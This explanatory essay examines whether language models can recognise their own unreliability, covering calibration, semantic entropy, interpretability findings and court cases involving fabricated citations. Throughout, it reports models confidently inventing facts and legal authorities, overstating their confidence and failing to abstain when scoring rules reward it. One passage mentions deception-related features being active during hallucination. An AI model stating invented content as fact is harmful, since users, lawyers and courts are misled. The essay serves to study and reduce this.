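Sceptics think waiting for a better model is pointless because no model will ever stop hallucinating. They say a language model only predicts words and has no access to the truth, so it can't tell a fact from a guess. Many of them know the technology well. Some argue on philosophical grounds that models are indifferent to truth, and others cite a mathematical proof that hallucination is inevitable. Their view also includes the factual claim that a model has no information about how reliable its answers are. This claim matters most for choosing a remedy, and the evidence is largely against it.

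### The bullshit argument

Leon Furze's *What are AI hallucinations?* gives a well-informed version of the sceptical view. Furze, who trains and advises organisations on AI, accepts that error rates have fallen and expects them to keep falling. But he doesn't think the problem is solvable in current language models, because a model produces true and false sentences the same way, by choosing probable words. He credits the linguist Emily Bender for the point that the difference between the two exists only for the reader. This is also what people usually mean when they say everything a model writes is a hallucination.

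Furze draws on the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater, who argued in a 2024 paper that "ChatGPT is bullshit". They use the word in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, in which a bullshitter doesn't care what the truth is, unlike a liar, who knows it and hides it. They argue that ChatGPT's output is bullshit even when it is correct, because its designers made it to write text that looks like a person's, not to track the truth. They call this "soft" bullshit because it requires no intention to mislead anyone about what the program is doing. Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes* made the same case to general readers.

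Fisher (2024), a philosopher at Cardiff University, thinks this is broadly right but sees a difficulty. Something without a mind may not count as saying anything, just as stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" do not greet anyone. She therefore proposes a definition that doesn't require a mind, on which a model bullshits when it answers a factual question without first assessing whether the answer is true. Models can bullshit in this sense, but suitable safeguards could prevent it.

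Fisher asked ChatGPT about the former British prime minister John Major falling into a pond. In October 2023 it described the accident in detail, including the laughter of onlookers. In November, given the same prompt, it replied that there was no record of such an incident. It seemed to Fisher that ChatGPT had begun to check its answers. One reply from each month is weak evidence of that, because the difference could be due to chance or new training.

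A model that is indifferent to truth may still contain information about it, just as a thermometer contains information about temperature. The same process produces true and false answers, but it may behave measurably differently in the two cases.

The bullshit argument leads people towards particular remedies. Furze writes that someone who thinks a model is hallucinating will try to show it real sources, while someone who thinks it is bullshitting won't expect sources to change what it fundamentally does. He concludes that people will always have to check the model's work. Hicks and his co-authors hoped their description would deter students from using chatbots, according to *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, a Times Higher Education article whose author rejects the argument.

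Thoughtworks' *We need to treat AI hallucinations as a feature, not a bug* offers a business version of this belief. It recommends sorting tasks by how likely a hallucination is and how much harm it would do. Staff could trust a summary of a simple document, but should verify a summary of an earnings report and avoid asking a model without sources for medical advice. This is sensible, but it sorts whole tasks rather than individual answers, so staff would have to check every earnings summary equally carefully, with nothing to show them which ones are doubtful.

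### What the proof of inevitability covers

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) proves that every language model hallucinates, whatever its design, training data or prompts. The proof replaces the real world with a formal one in which each input has exactly one correct output. A model hallucinates in this world if it gives an incorrect output for at least one input, no matter how long it is trained.

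The proof uses diagonalisation, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor developed to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Imagine a list of all models, a list of all questions, and a table of every model's answers. The proof then defines the truth so that it contradicts the first model on the first question, the second model on the second question, and so on:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
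|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | **yes** | no | no |
| Model B | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model C | no | no | **no** |
| Truth, as the proof defines it | no | no | yes |

Every model on the list is now wrong at least once. More training doesn't help, because the list can include each model at every stage of its training. If the questions have more than two possible answers, the truth can also differ from the answers of all the models listed so far, which makes each model wrong on infinitely many questions.

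The proof defines the correct answers after the models' answers are fixed. It therefore shows that, for any model, there is some possible set of correct answers that the model gets partly wrong, but not that the real world is such a case. The proof also applies to a pocket calculator, which correctly adds numbers that nobody has entered before, but only if arithmetic is redefined so that, for example, 3 + 8 is not 11.

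Xu and colleagues also name real problems that are too hard for today's models. One is listing every string of n letters that can be made from two letters, such as a and b. There are 2ⁿ such strings, or about a trillion when n is 40. Mohsin and colleagues add the halting problem, which asks whether a computer program will ever stop running. No method can answer this for every program, so they conclude that any model will get infinitely many cases wrong. But their proof allows the model to answer only 0 or 1. A model that could also reply "I can't work that out" would not have to give a wrong answer.

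Kalai and colleagues reply that a model can abstain. If it can't decrypt a message, for example, "I don't know" is a valid answer. Even a simple program can avoid hallucination by abstaining whenever it lacks an answer, so they conclude that hallucination is inevitable only for base models. Xu and colleagues partly concede this when they write that a model that never answers never hallucinates. But their formal definition counts any output other than the correct one as a hallucination, which would include "I don't know". They ask whether a general problem solver can always be right, while Kalai and colleagues ask whether a model can avoid stating falsehoods.

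*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki, He and colleagues, 2025) accepts the proof and strengthens it, but argues that it can't explain the hallucinations people encounter. Infinitely many errors can still be very rare. Suppose a model fails on every question longer than 10,000 words and on no others. There are infinitely many such questions, but if they make up one in a million of the questions people ask, the error rate is one in a million.

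Suzuki and colleagues prove that the probability of hallucination can be made as close to zero as one likes, given enough good training data, a suitable training method and knowledge of how long people's questions tend to be. However, they assume nothing about how facts relate to one another. Without such patterns to learn from, a model would need training data that covers nearly every question people are likely to ask, which is impractical.

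| | What is inevitable | Whether abstention avoids it |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Some outputs that differ from the correct one, for some possible set of correct answers | Only if the model never answers a new question |
| Mohsin and colleagues (halting problem) | Infinitely many wrong answers to a problem that no program can solve in general | It would, but their proof doesn't allow it |
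| Kalai and colleagues | False statements by base models that match the probabilities of their training text | Yes |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Errors on infinitely many inputs, which may still be extremely rare | They make errors rare through training instead |

Xu and colleagues also conclude from the proof that models should not make safety-critical decisions without external aids such as databases, programmed safeguards and human control. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise infers that retrieval and human intervention are indispensable. These remedies are useful, but the proof gives no reason to neglect improving the model itself. It shows that a model can't always be right, but doesn't settle whether the model can recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

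### How to measure calibration

To measure calibration, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and compare each group's confidence with the share of its answers that are right. In this invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | 80 | 40% | 10 points |
| 70% | 300 | 180 | 60% | 10 points |
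| 90% | 500 | 430 | 86% | 4 points |

The usual summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by the number of answers in each group:

**(200 × 10 + 300 × 10 + 500 × 4) ÷ 1,000 = 7 percentage points**

This model is overconfident in every group, but its confidence is still informative, because its answers at 90% confidence are right more than twice as often as those at 50%. Another model might also be right on 69% of the questions but state 69% confidence every time. Its calibration error would be zero, but its confidence would not help a user decide which answers to check.

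Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A common measure is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. In the example this is about 73%, compared with 50% for a model whose confidence is uninformative.

Poor calibration is easier to correct than poor discrimination. If a developer knows that answers given with 90% confidence are right 86% of the time, they can display 86% instead. But relabelling cannot help if the model gives right and wrong answers the same confidence.

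### What the early tests found

A 2022 study by Kadavath and colleagues, cited in *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026), found that larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions and could evaluate their own answers. Müller and colleagues add that this calibration applies to the model's internal probabilities, which users don't normally see.

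A year later, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had lost much of its calibration in post-training. On multiple-choice questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy rose from under 1 percentage point before reinforcement learning to about 7 points afterwards. Kalai and colleagues reprint these results and explain that pretraining rewards a model for matching probabilities, while reinforcement learning trains it for other goals. Because the loss came from a choice of training method, it is poor evidence that models cannot assess their own uncertainty. Both studies also tested models that developers have since replaced.

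Kalai and colleagues prove that a model that makes no errors must be badly calibrated to the frequencies in its training text. An honest assistant that replies "I don't know" may depart from those frequencies, but its stated confidence can still match its accuracy.

### Signals inside the model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a signal of this kind in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One group of features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular concepts) is active by default and makes the model decline to answer. A familiar name, such as Michael Jordan, activates other features that suppress this group, so the model can reply that he plays basketball. The made-up name Michael Batkin doesn't activate them, so the model declines to name a sport.

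The researchers then switched on the features for known names while asking about Batkin, and the model made up a sport for him. This shows that the signal influences whether the model answers, and isn't just correlated with answering.

The signal can also be misleading. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. They suggest that his name was familiar enough to suppress the default refusal even though the model didn't know his papers. If so, the signal reflected familiarity with the name rather than knowledge of the answer. The study examined only a few prompts in a model that is now old, so it shows that such a signal can exist but not how reliable it is.

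Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* argues, against the sceptics, that a model knows its guess is probably wrong. It compares the model to a student who invents an essay in the hope of a few marks. As evidence, it mentions research in which features related to deception were active while a model hallucinated. That would suggest something inside the model differs when it guesses. But the same features might also be active when a model writes fiction, so they don't establish that it knows it is guessing.

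Other researchers are trying to build detectors from internal measurements. *What are Models Thinking about?* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares such measurements for factual and hallucinated output, using one dataset for false claims about the world and another for summaries that depart from a news article. Some measurements concern attention, the process by which a model gives some parts of the text more weight than others.

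| Internal measurement | False claims about the world | Unfaithful news summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Share of attention on earlier text | No clear difference | Lower in hallucinations |
| How widely attention is spread | Wider in hallucinations | Slightly wider in hallucinations |
| Average activity in each layer | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| How concentrated the activity is | No clear difference | No clear difference |

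A detector based on the first measurement could work well on summaries and fail on factual questions, so anyone using one needs to test it on their own tasks. The negative results in the last two rows are less conclusive than they look, because averages can hide a pattern in parts of a layer. Customers usually can't see inside a commercial model, so its developer would have to supply the detector.

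### Asking the same question again

Repeated answers can reveal uncertainty without any access to a model's internals. Semantic entropy is the best-known measure of this kind. A program asks the model the same question several times, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates how widely they are spread:

**semantic entropy = −Σ p log₂ p**

Here p is the share of answers in each group. Answers are grouped by meaning because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are different texts but the same answer. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is 0. If five give one date, three another and two a third, it is about 1.5, and if all ten give different dates, it is about 3.3. A product could withhold an answer when the entropy is above a chosen limit.

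The main weakness, as Müller and colleagues point out, is that methods based on inconsistency can't detect errors that a model makes every time.

In February 2026, Kalai and his co-authors tested a simpler version of this idea, a consistency check in which they asked each question only twice. Their SimpleQA results are enough to estimate how well the check worked and how much it missed.

| Model | Share of answers wrong, without the check | Share of withheld answers that were wrong | Share of remaining answers still wrong |
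|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28% | 66% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 81% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 71% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45% | 77% | 37% |

These estimates are approximate because they come from rounded figures. For every model, the answers that changed were much more likely to be wrong than its answers overall. This would not happen if the models' output contained no information about their uncertainty. But between an eighth and more than a third of the answers that stayed the same were also wrong, so agreement between two answers is far from proof that they are right. The check also doubles the number of answers the model must produce.

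### Can a model act on its uncertainty?

Users may want to ask the model how sure it is, as some of the computer engineering students did, but this works only if the model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.

The 2026 experiment also tested something similar by telling four leading models how it would score errors. When answering was worthwhile only above 75% confidence, each model got fewer than 75% of its answers right, and all four fell short of a 90% threshold too. The models were therefore substantially overconfident or failed to follow the scoring rule.

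GPT-5-mini's abstentions were much better targeted at questions it would have got wrong. On SimpleQA, it was right on about 43% of the questions it answered without being told to guess, but on only about 10% of the extra ones it answered when told to.

Models may also use their information in one situation and fail to use it in another. For example, Gemini 3.6 Flash usually rejected invented terms when asked whether they existed, but often explained them when asked what they meant. Some coding models also supplied code for a package while warning that it might not exist.

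These results contradict the claim by Shoufan and Esmaeil, in their study of students' misconceptions, that language models "cannot recognize uncertainty at all". They cite research by Griot and colleagues (2025) in which models consistently failed to assess the limits of their knowledge and gave confident answers when they lacked information. The penalty experiment found such failures in much newer models too. But these failures show that models often don't act on their uncertainty, which is a weaker claim than that they cannot recognize it.

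### Remedies the sceptical belief neglects

Someone who believes that a model has no information about its own reliability has little reason to ask a supplier for it. This is an inference, since none of these studies measured how sceptics choose products. But although Furze expects future models to learn to say "I don't know", his main advice is to check everything. The Thoughtworks method sorts tasks without using any signal from the model, and the medical respondents suggested human checking far more often than confidence scores.

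A confidence display shows users how uncertain the model is. The confidence figure should come from a measurement, such as how often similar answers turned out to be right, because a percentage that the model writes itself may be another guess. Each claim should also have its own figure, since a single one for a whole report can't show that the history is reliable but one of the dates is doubtful.

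An abstention threshold hides answers below a chosen level of confidence. That level should be based on measured accuracy rather than the confidence the model states. In the invented example above, a hospital that wants at least 90% of displayed answers to be right could not show even the "90%" group, because only 86% of those answers are correct.

The third remedy is to have a person check doubtful answers. Suppose an organisation using the same model can check 500 of the 1,000 answers, and its staff catch every error in those 500. The model makes 310 errors in all.

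| Which 500 answers staff check | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| A random half | About 155 | About 155 |
| All those with 50% or 70% confidence | 240 | 70 |

Staff catch about 55% more errors with the same amount of work. The confidence figures don't need to be perfectly calibrated for this, as long as they tend to be lower for wrong answers.

The 70 remaining errors are all in answers that the model gave with 90% confidence. An organisation that sends only doubtful answers to its staff would miss them. Staff should therefore also check a random sample of the confident answers, and repeat this after each update, since a new version may be confident about different things.

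## Warnings, sources and human checking

Sending doubtful answers to staff works only if the staff catch the errors. No technical remedy removes every false answer, so the last protection is a person who checks. Most of the medical respondents said they did check. Court filings are the best record of how these checks fail, because opposing lawyers have a reason to look up every citation and judges write down what went wrong.

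### Invented cases in court filings

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list called *AI Hallucination Cases* of court decisions about hallucinated material, usually citations to cases that don't exist. The list generally includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on such material. NPR (2025) reported that it had 206 cases in July 2025, and by 17 May 2026 it had 1,455. By 10 October it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill. The list grew by about five cases a day between May and October.

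The list leaves out errors that nobody noticed, so the real number must be higher. But it also includes people who represent themselves, and it doesn't show how many filings used AI without any problem, so we can't tell from it whether lawyers are becoming more careless or just using AI more.

Some lawyers say they did not know the danger. PC Gamer's *Judge sends hangdog lawyer to AI school after he's caught using ChatGPT* quotes a judge's reply that any lawyer still unaware of it "is living in a cloud". AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports that another judge fined a lawyer $1,000 and sent him on a three-hour course. Both judges treated the problem at least partly as a lack of knowledge.

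A Delaware case shows that knowledge may not be enough. Will (2026), a judge on the state's Court of Chancery, sets out the events in *Kevin Leiske et al. v. Robert Gregory Kidd et al*. In January 2026 the plaintiffs' lawyer filed a brief that he had revised with an AI tool. Five days later the defendants pointed out fictitious citations, fabricated quotations and false statements of law. The lawyer admitted that he had not verified the citations and attributed the oversight to a paralegal's review. He also filed a correction that removed the quotation marks around the false statements but kept the statements.

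For example, the corrected brief still cited *Perconti v. Thornton Oil Corp.* for the idea that people who manage a company on others' behalf nearly always have a financial stake aligned with it. That idea isn't in the case, which concerns the use of company money for personal benefit. When the defendants objected again, the lawyer replied that the cited authorities "are real" and supported his arguments.

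According to Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, he chaired his firm's AI subcommittee, led training on AI, and was running a pilot of Perplexity Enterprise, an AI search tool. He had left the citations to a junior lawyer and a paralegal, and did not recheck them. Neither account suggests that he thought AI tools never make things up. His mistake seems to have been assuming that someone else's check had dealt with the risk. Someone needed to open each cited decision and compare it with the brief, and the correction suggests that he skipped this step a second time.

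In November the court ordered him to pay $2,500. It did not order him to take a course, because he had already taken several. It did not penalize his firm, which had a policy requiring an experienced lawyer to review AI output and had trained more than 200 employees. Will had written earlier that a lawyer can't delegate the duty of checking to a paralegal, let alone an AI program. In February 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas took a similar view, finding that all five lawyers who signed filings with fabricated authorities had broken the rules.

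### Asking again and looking it up

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When the court and the other side challenged the citations, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the decisions. Charlotin notes that these also came from ChatGPT and contained more false citations. The lawyers had not consulted anything outside the model.

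Asking again can still be useful if the user looks for disagreement, such as the three different birthdays DeepSeek gave for Kalai. Repetition works less well when there are few possible answers. If a model answers a yes-or-no question at random, two answers will agree half the time, and four will all agree one time in eight.

Asking a model the same question twice doesn't catch errors it makes consistently. If a model has learned a popular myth and repeats it 95% of the time, two answers will both repeat the myth about 90% of the time, and the user may take their agreement as confirmation. The same can happen when the question contains a false assumption, because the assumption is still there the second time.

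The user should repeat the question in a new conversation, because in the same conversation the first answer is part of the model's input and can influence the second. Asking "are you sure?" is an even weaker test, since some of the computer engineering students had seen models change their answers merely because the user objected.

An outside source helps because it doesn't share the model's errors. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* is about police testimony that ChatGPT made up. A reader could settle what a witness had said by checking the trial record, but not by asking ChatGPT again.

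Looking up a citation can mean checking that the source exists or checking that it supports the claim. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* mentions a 2026 change to court rules under which filers must verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited". A database search can establish in a minute that *Perconti* exists, but someone has to read it to discover that it doesn't support the brief. The errors that Magesh and colleagues found in legal research software were mostly citations of real sources that didn't support the claims.

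### Warnings and search results

Most chatbots display a general warning that they can make mistakes, and courts have issued warnings too. The National Law Review reported that a California appeal court published an opinion in September 2025 "as a warning" about AI citations. Charlotin's list has grown about tenfold since that summer, though it might have grown faster without such warnings. Experiments are better evidence of what warnings do.

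In *Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024), Nahar, Seo and colleagues showed 419 people in the United States 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true. The researchers had told the model to include a subtle falsehood in another six and an obvious one in the remaining six. The three versions of the answer to what colour the sun looks from space, for instance, were white, pale violet and neon green. With every answer, about half of the participants saw a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts.

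*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment with 560 people and newer models. One group saw only the answers, another also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves. In both experiments, participants rated each answer from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate).

| What participants had | True answers | Subtle falsehoods | Obvious falsehoods |
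|---|---|---|---|
| 2024: answer only | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| 2024: answer and warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| 2025: answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| 2025: answer and search results | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| 2025: answer and their own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

The warning made people slightly more suspicious of false answers without making them doubt true ones. Search results had a larger effect, but the comparison is rough because the experiments used different models. People in every group still rated subtle falsehoods above the middle of the scale. About nine in ten sets of search results contained a correct answer, so showing people the truth next to a falsehood doesn't ensure that they notice the conflict.

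Running the search themselves, unlike seeing ready-made results, also made people more confident in true answers. This is useful because someone who distrusts everything rejects correct answers too. However, the third group had to search, so the experiment can't show how many people would choose to search at work. Both experiments also asked people to judge accuracy, which someone hurrying to finish a report may not think to do.

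Participants in the experiment who had search results rated the chatbot lower overall, at about 3.3 instead of 3.55, probably because they noticed more of its errors. This gives suppliers a reason not to make checking easy, because doing so could lose them customers to competitors that don't.

Warnings seem less effective in tests closer to real decisions. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews 18 studies and finds that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, the warning "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, with 400 people, a permanent disclaimer and two other measures sometimes reduced reliance on wrong answers but generally did not help people tell good advice from bad.

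Sources worked better in the reviewed studies because they make checking easier. Explanations could do harm. In a large experiment by Kim and colleagues (not the medical researchers), adding an explanation made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. Sources help only if people open them. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, cite research in which people trusted answers with references, even fabricated ones, and lost trust once they checked them.

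### Advice with an organisation's name on it

A customer who asks an airline's chatbot about a refund may reasonably assume that the airline has checked the answer. Blanchard and colleagues suspect that a company's branding makes people less careful, particularly when the company advertises its system as reliable. They found few studies of branded chatbots and no direct proof, and most of the evidence comes from searches, quizzes and simulated advice.

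A review of 18 studies separates being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. A person may doubt an answer but use it anyway, or check it and miss the error. All 18 studies examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two examined scepticism. So when a warning fails, researchers often can't tell whether people ignored it, didn't check the answer or checked it badly, and each failure needs a different remedy.

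The review also includes a trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios. When researchers tested the language models alone, the models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their ordinary resources. Adding a person can therefore cause correct answers to be lost, even though it can also catch wrong ones.

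Disclaimers may not protect the organisation either. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### Managers told that an AI is an employee

Some firms now give AI agents names, job descriptions and places on the organisation chart. Wiles, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Putting AI on the Org Chart*, tested whether this affects how carefully people check the agents' work. The researchers, from Boston University and the consulting firm BCG, surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and analysed an experiment with 813 of them. Each manager had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. All the managers were given the same documents, but some read that an AI tool had drafted them, some that an AI employee called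 ALEX-3 had, and some that a human employee called Alex had.

The label made no significant difference on average, but it did among managers whose firms already listed AI agents on their charts (23% of those surveyed). The table shows the results for this group. The review score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of errors that managers found with the share of their flags that were right. The second column of figures is the first adjusted by the label's estimated effect.

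| | "AI tool" | "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Review score | 0.44 | about 0.37 |
| Asked for another review when this could cost them money | 50% | about 72% |
| Responsibility managers gave themselves | 51% | about 42% |
| Responsibility managers gave the AI | 19% | about 27% |

Managers who saw the "AI employee" label caught fewer errors and passed more of the work to someone else. Asking for another review was sometimes reasonable, since the experiment rewarded managers who asked after missing most of the errors. But it adds work for a colleague, who may be no better at finding errors.

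BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) says the research found that managers identified 18% fewer errors, and Rogelberg's *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (2026) also presents the effect as general. Neither mentions that it appeared only in a subgroup. If that subgroup made up the same share of the experiment as of the survey, it contained about 190 managers, or roughly 60 per label. The result is a good reason for firms with AI "employees" to test their own reviewers, but it is weak evidence about everyone else.

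Managers who believed that an ordinary AI tool had written the documents scored an average of only 0.48 on their reviews, a less publicised result that may matter more. They were experienced and were looking for errors in familiar kinds of document, though under time pressure. A firm that relies on human review to catch nearly everything should measure how much its reviewers miss, for example by planting known errors.

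### Does a better theory lead to better checking?

Beliefs about how a chatbot works influence whether some people check its answers. Ryser and colleagues surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, in the winter of 2024–25. One participant explained why they didn't check ChatGPT's answers: "I trust that the information was taken from valid Google sources". Someone with this view might well check more after learning that a model can write an answer without looking anything up.

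However, of the 187 participants who used language models, 82% were already familiar with hallucination, but only 38% said they always verified the output. Another 51% verified it selectively and 11% never did. The 38% figure may be too high, because some people who claimed to check everything also admitted to accepting summaries uncritically.

The best test of whether correcting a folk theory changes what people do would teach some people how models produce text, teach others nothing, and compare how many errors each group caught or which remedies they chose. None of the 18 studies reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues did this, judging by their descriptions in the review. The review covers people trying to complete tasks rather than education, so such experiments may exist elsewhere. But neither the review nor the student survey by Shoufan and Esmaeil provides evidence that correcting a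 folk theory changes behaviour.

The closest experiment in the review, by Cabrera and colleagues, gave people descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail. This helped them detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. They learned where to look for errors rather than why the errors occur. In another study, a lesson about AI as a source of information lowered people's general trust in AI but did not reduce the influence of particular false statements.

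These results suggest that a course should spend less time explaining next-word prediction and more on the errors staff will meet in their own work. A law firm could give staff a real case with a false description of it and have them find the passage that contradicts the description. A month later, the firm could plant similar errors and see whether trained staff catch more of them than colleagues who have not yet taken the course.

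### What a check costs and when it is worth it

People are much less willing to check when it may cost them money. In the experiment by Wiles and colleagues, 98% of managers in the "AI tool" group requested an additional review when it was free, but 45% did when a needless request would cost them money. Staff also need time to carry out a policy of checking everything.

A simple rule shows when a check pays for itself:

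**chance of an error × share of errors the check catches × harm from an error > cost of the check**

Suppose 5% of an assistant's legal citations are misleading, and reading the cited case catches 80% of these. If reading takes 20 minutes and a lawyer's time costs $300 an hour, each check costs $100 and is worth making if a misleading citation would do more than $2,500 of harm. These figures are invented, but the sanction alone cost the Delaware lawyer $2,500. A brief with 20 citations would need nearly seven hours of reading, which could easily exceed the time the assistant saved.

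When someone skips the check, other people often bear some of the harm. A New York judge quoted by AFP warned that the resulting errors waste the time and money of both the court and the opposing party. Courts have begun to make lawyers pay for the hours their opponents spent finding fabricated citations, as Barago (2026) describes in *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two Way Street*. In one case the bill was nearly $39,000, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. A company manager could do something similar by recording who had to correct an error and how long it took.

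A quarter of the users Ryser and colleagues surveyed said they decided whether to check based on the consequences of an error. That is sensible, but how hard it is to check matters too.

| | Easy to verify | Hard to verify |
|---|---|---|
| **Little harm if wrong** | A shop's opening hours: check if convenient | How critics received an old film: treat as a suggestion |
| **Serious harm if wrong** | A drug dose, or whether a court case exists: check every time | A diagnosis, or whether a case supports an argument: have an expert work from the original evidence |

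An assistant saves the least time on the last of these, because a proper check may take as long as doing the work without the assistant. People are also most tempted here to judge an answer by whether it sounds right. Several participants in the survey relied on this kind of intuition. People can spot a neon green sun that way, but they would probably miss the false account of *Perconti*.

Organisations can make some claims easier to verify by requiring an exact quotation and a page number for each. A program can search the source for the quotation in seconds, and a person can then read the surrounding paragraph. The Delaware correction made checking harder by removing the quotation marks from false statements. A word search could have shown that the quoted words were not in the cases, but once the marks were gone, a reader had to read each decision to find out that it did not support the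 brief.
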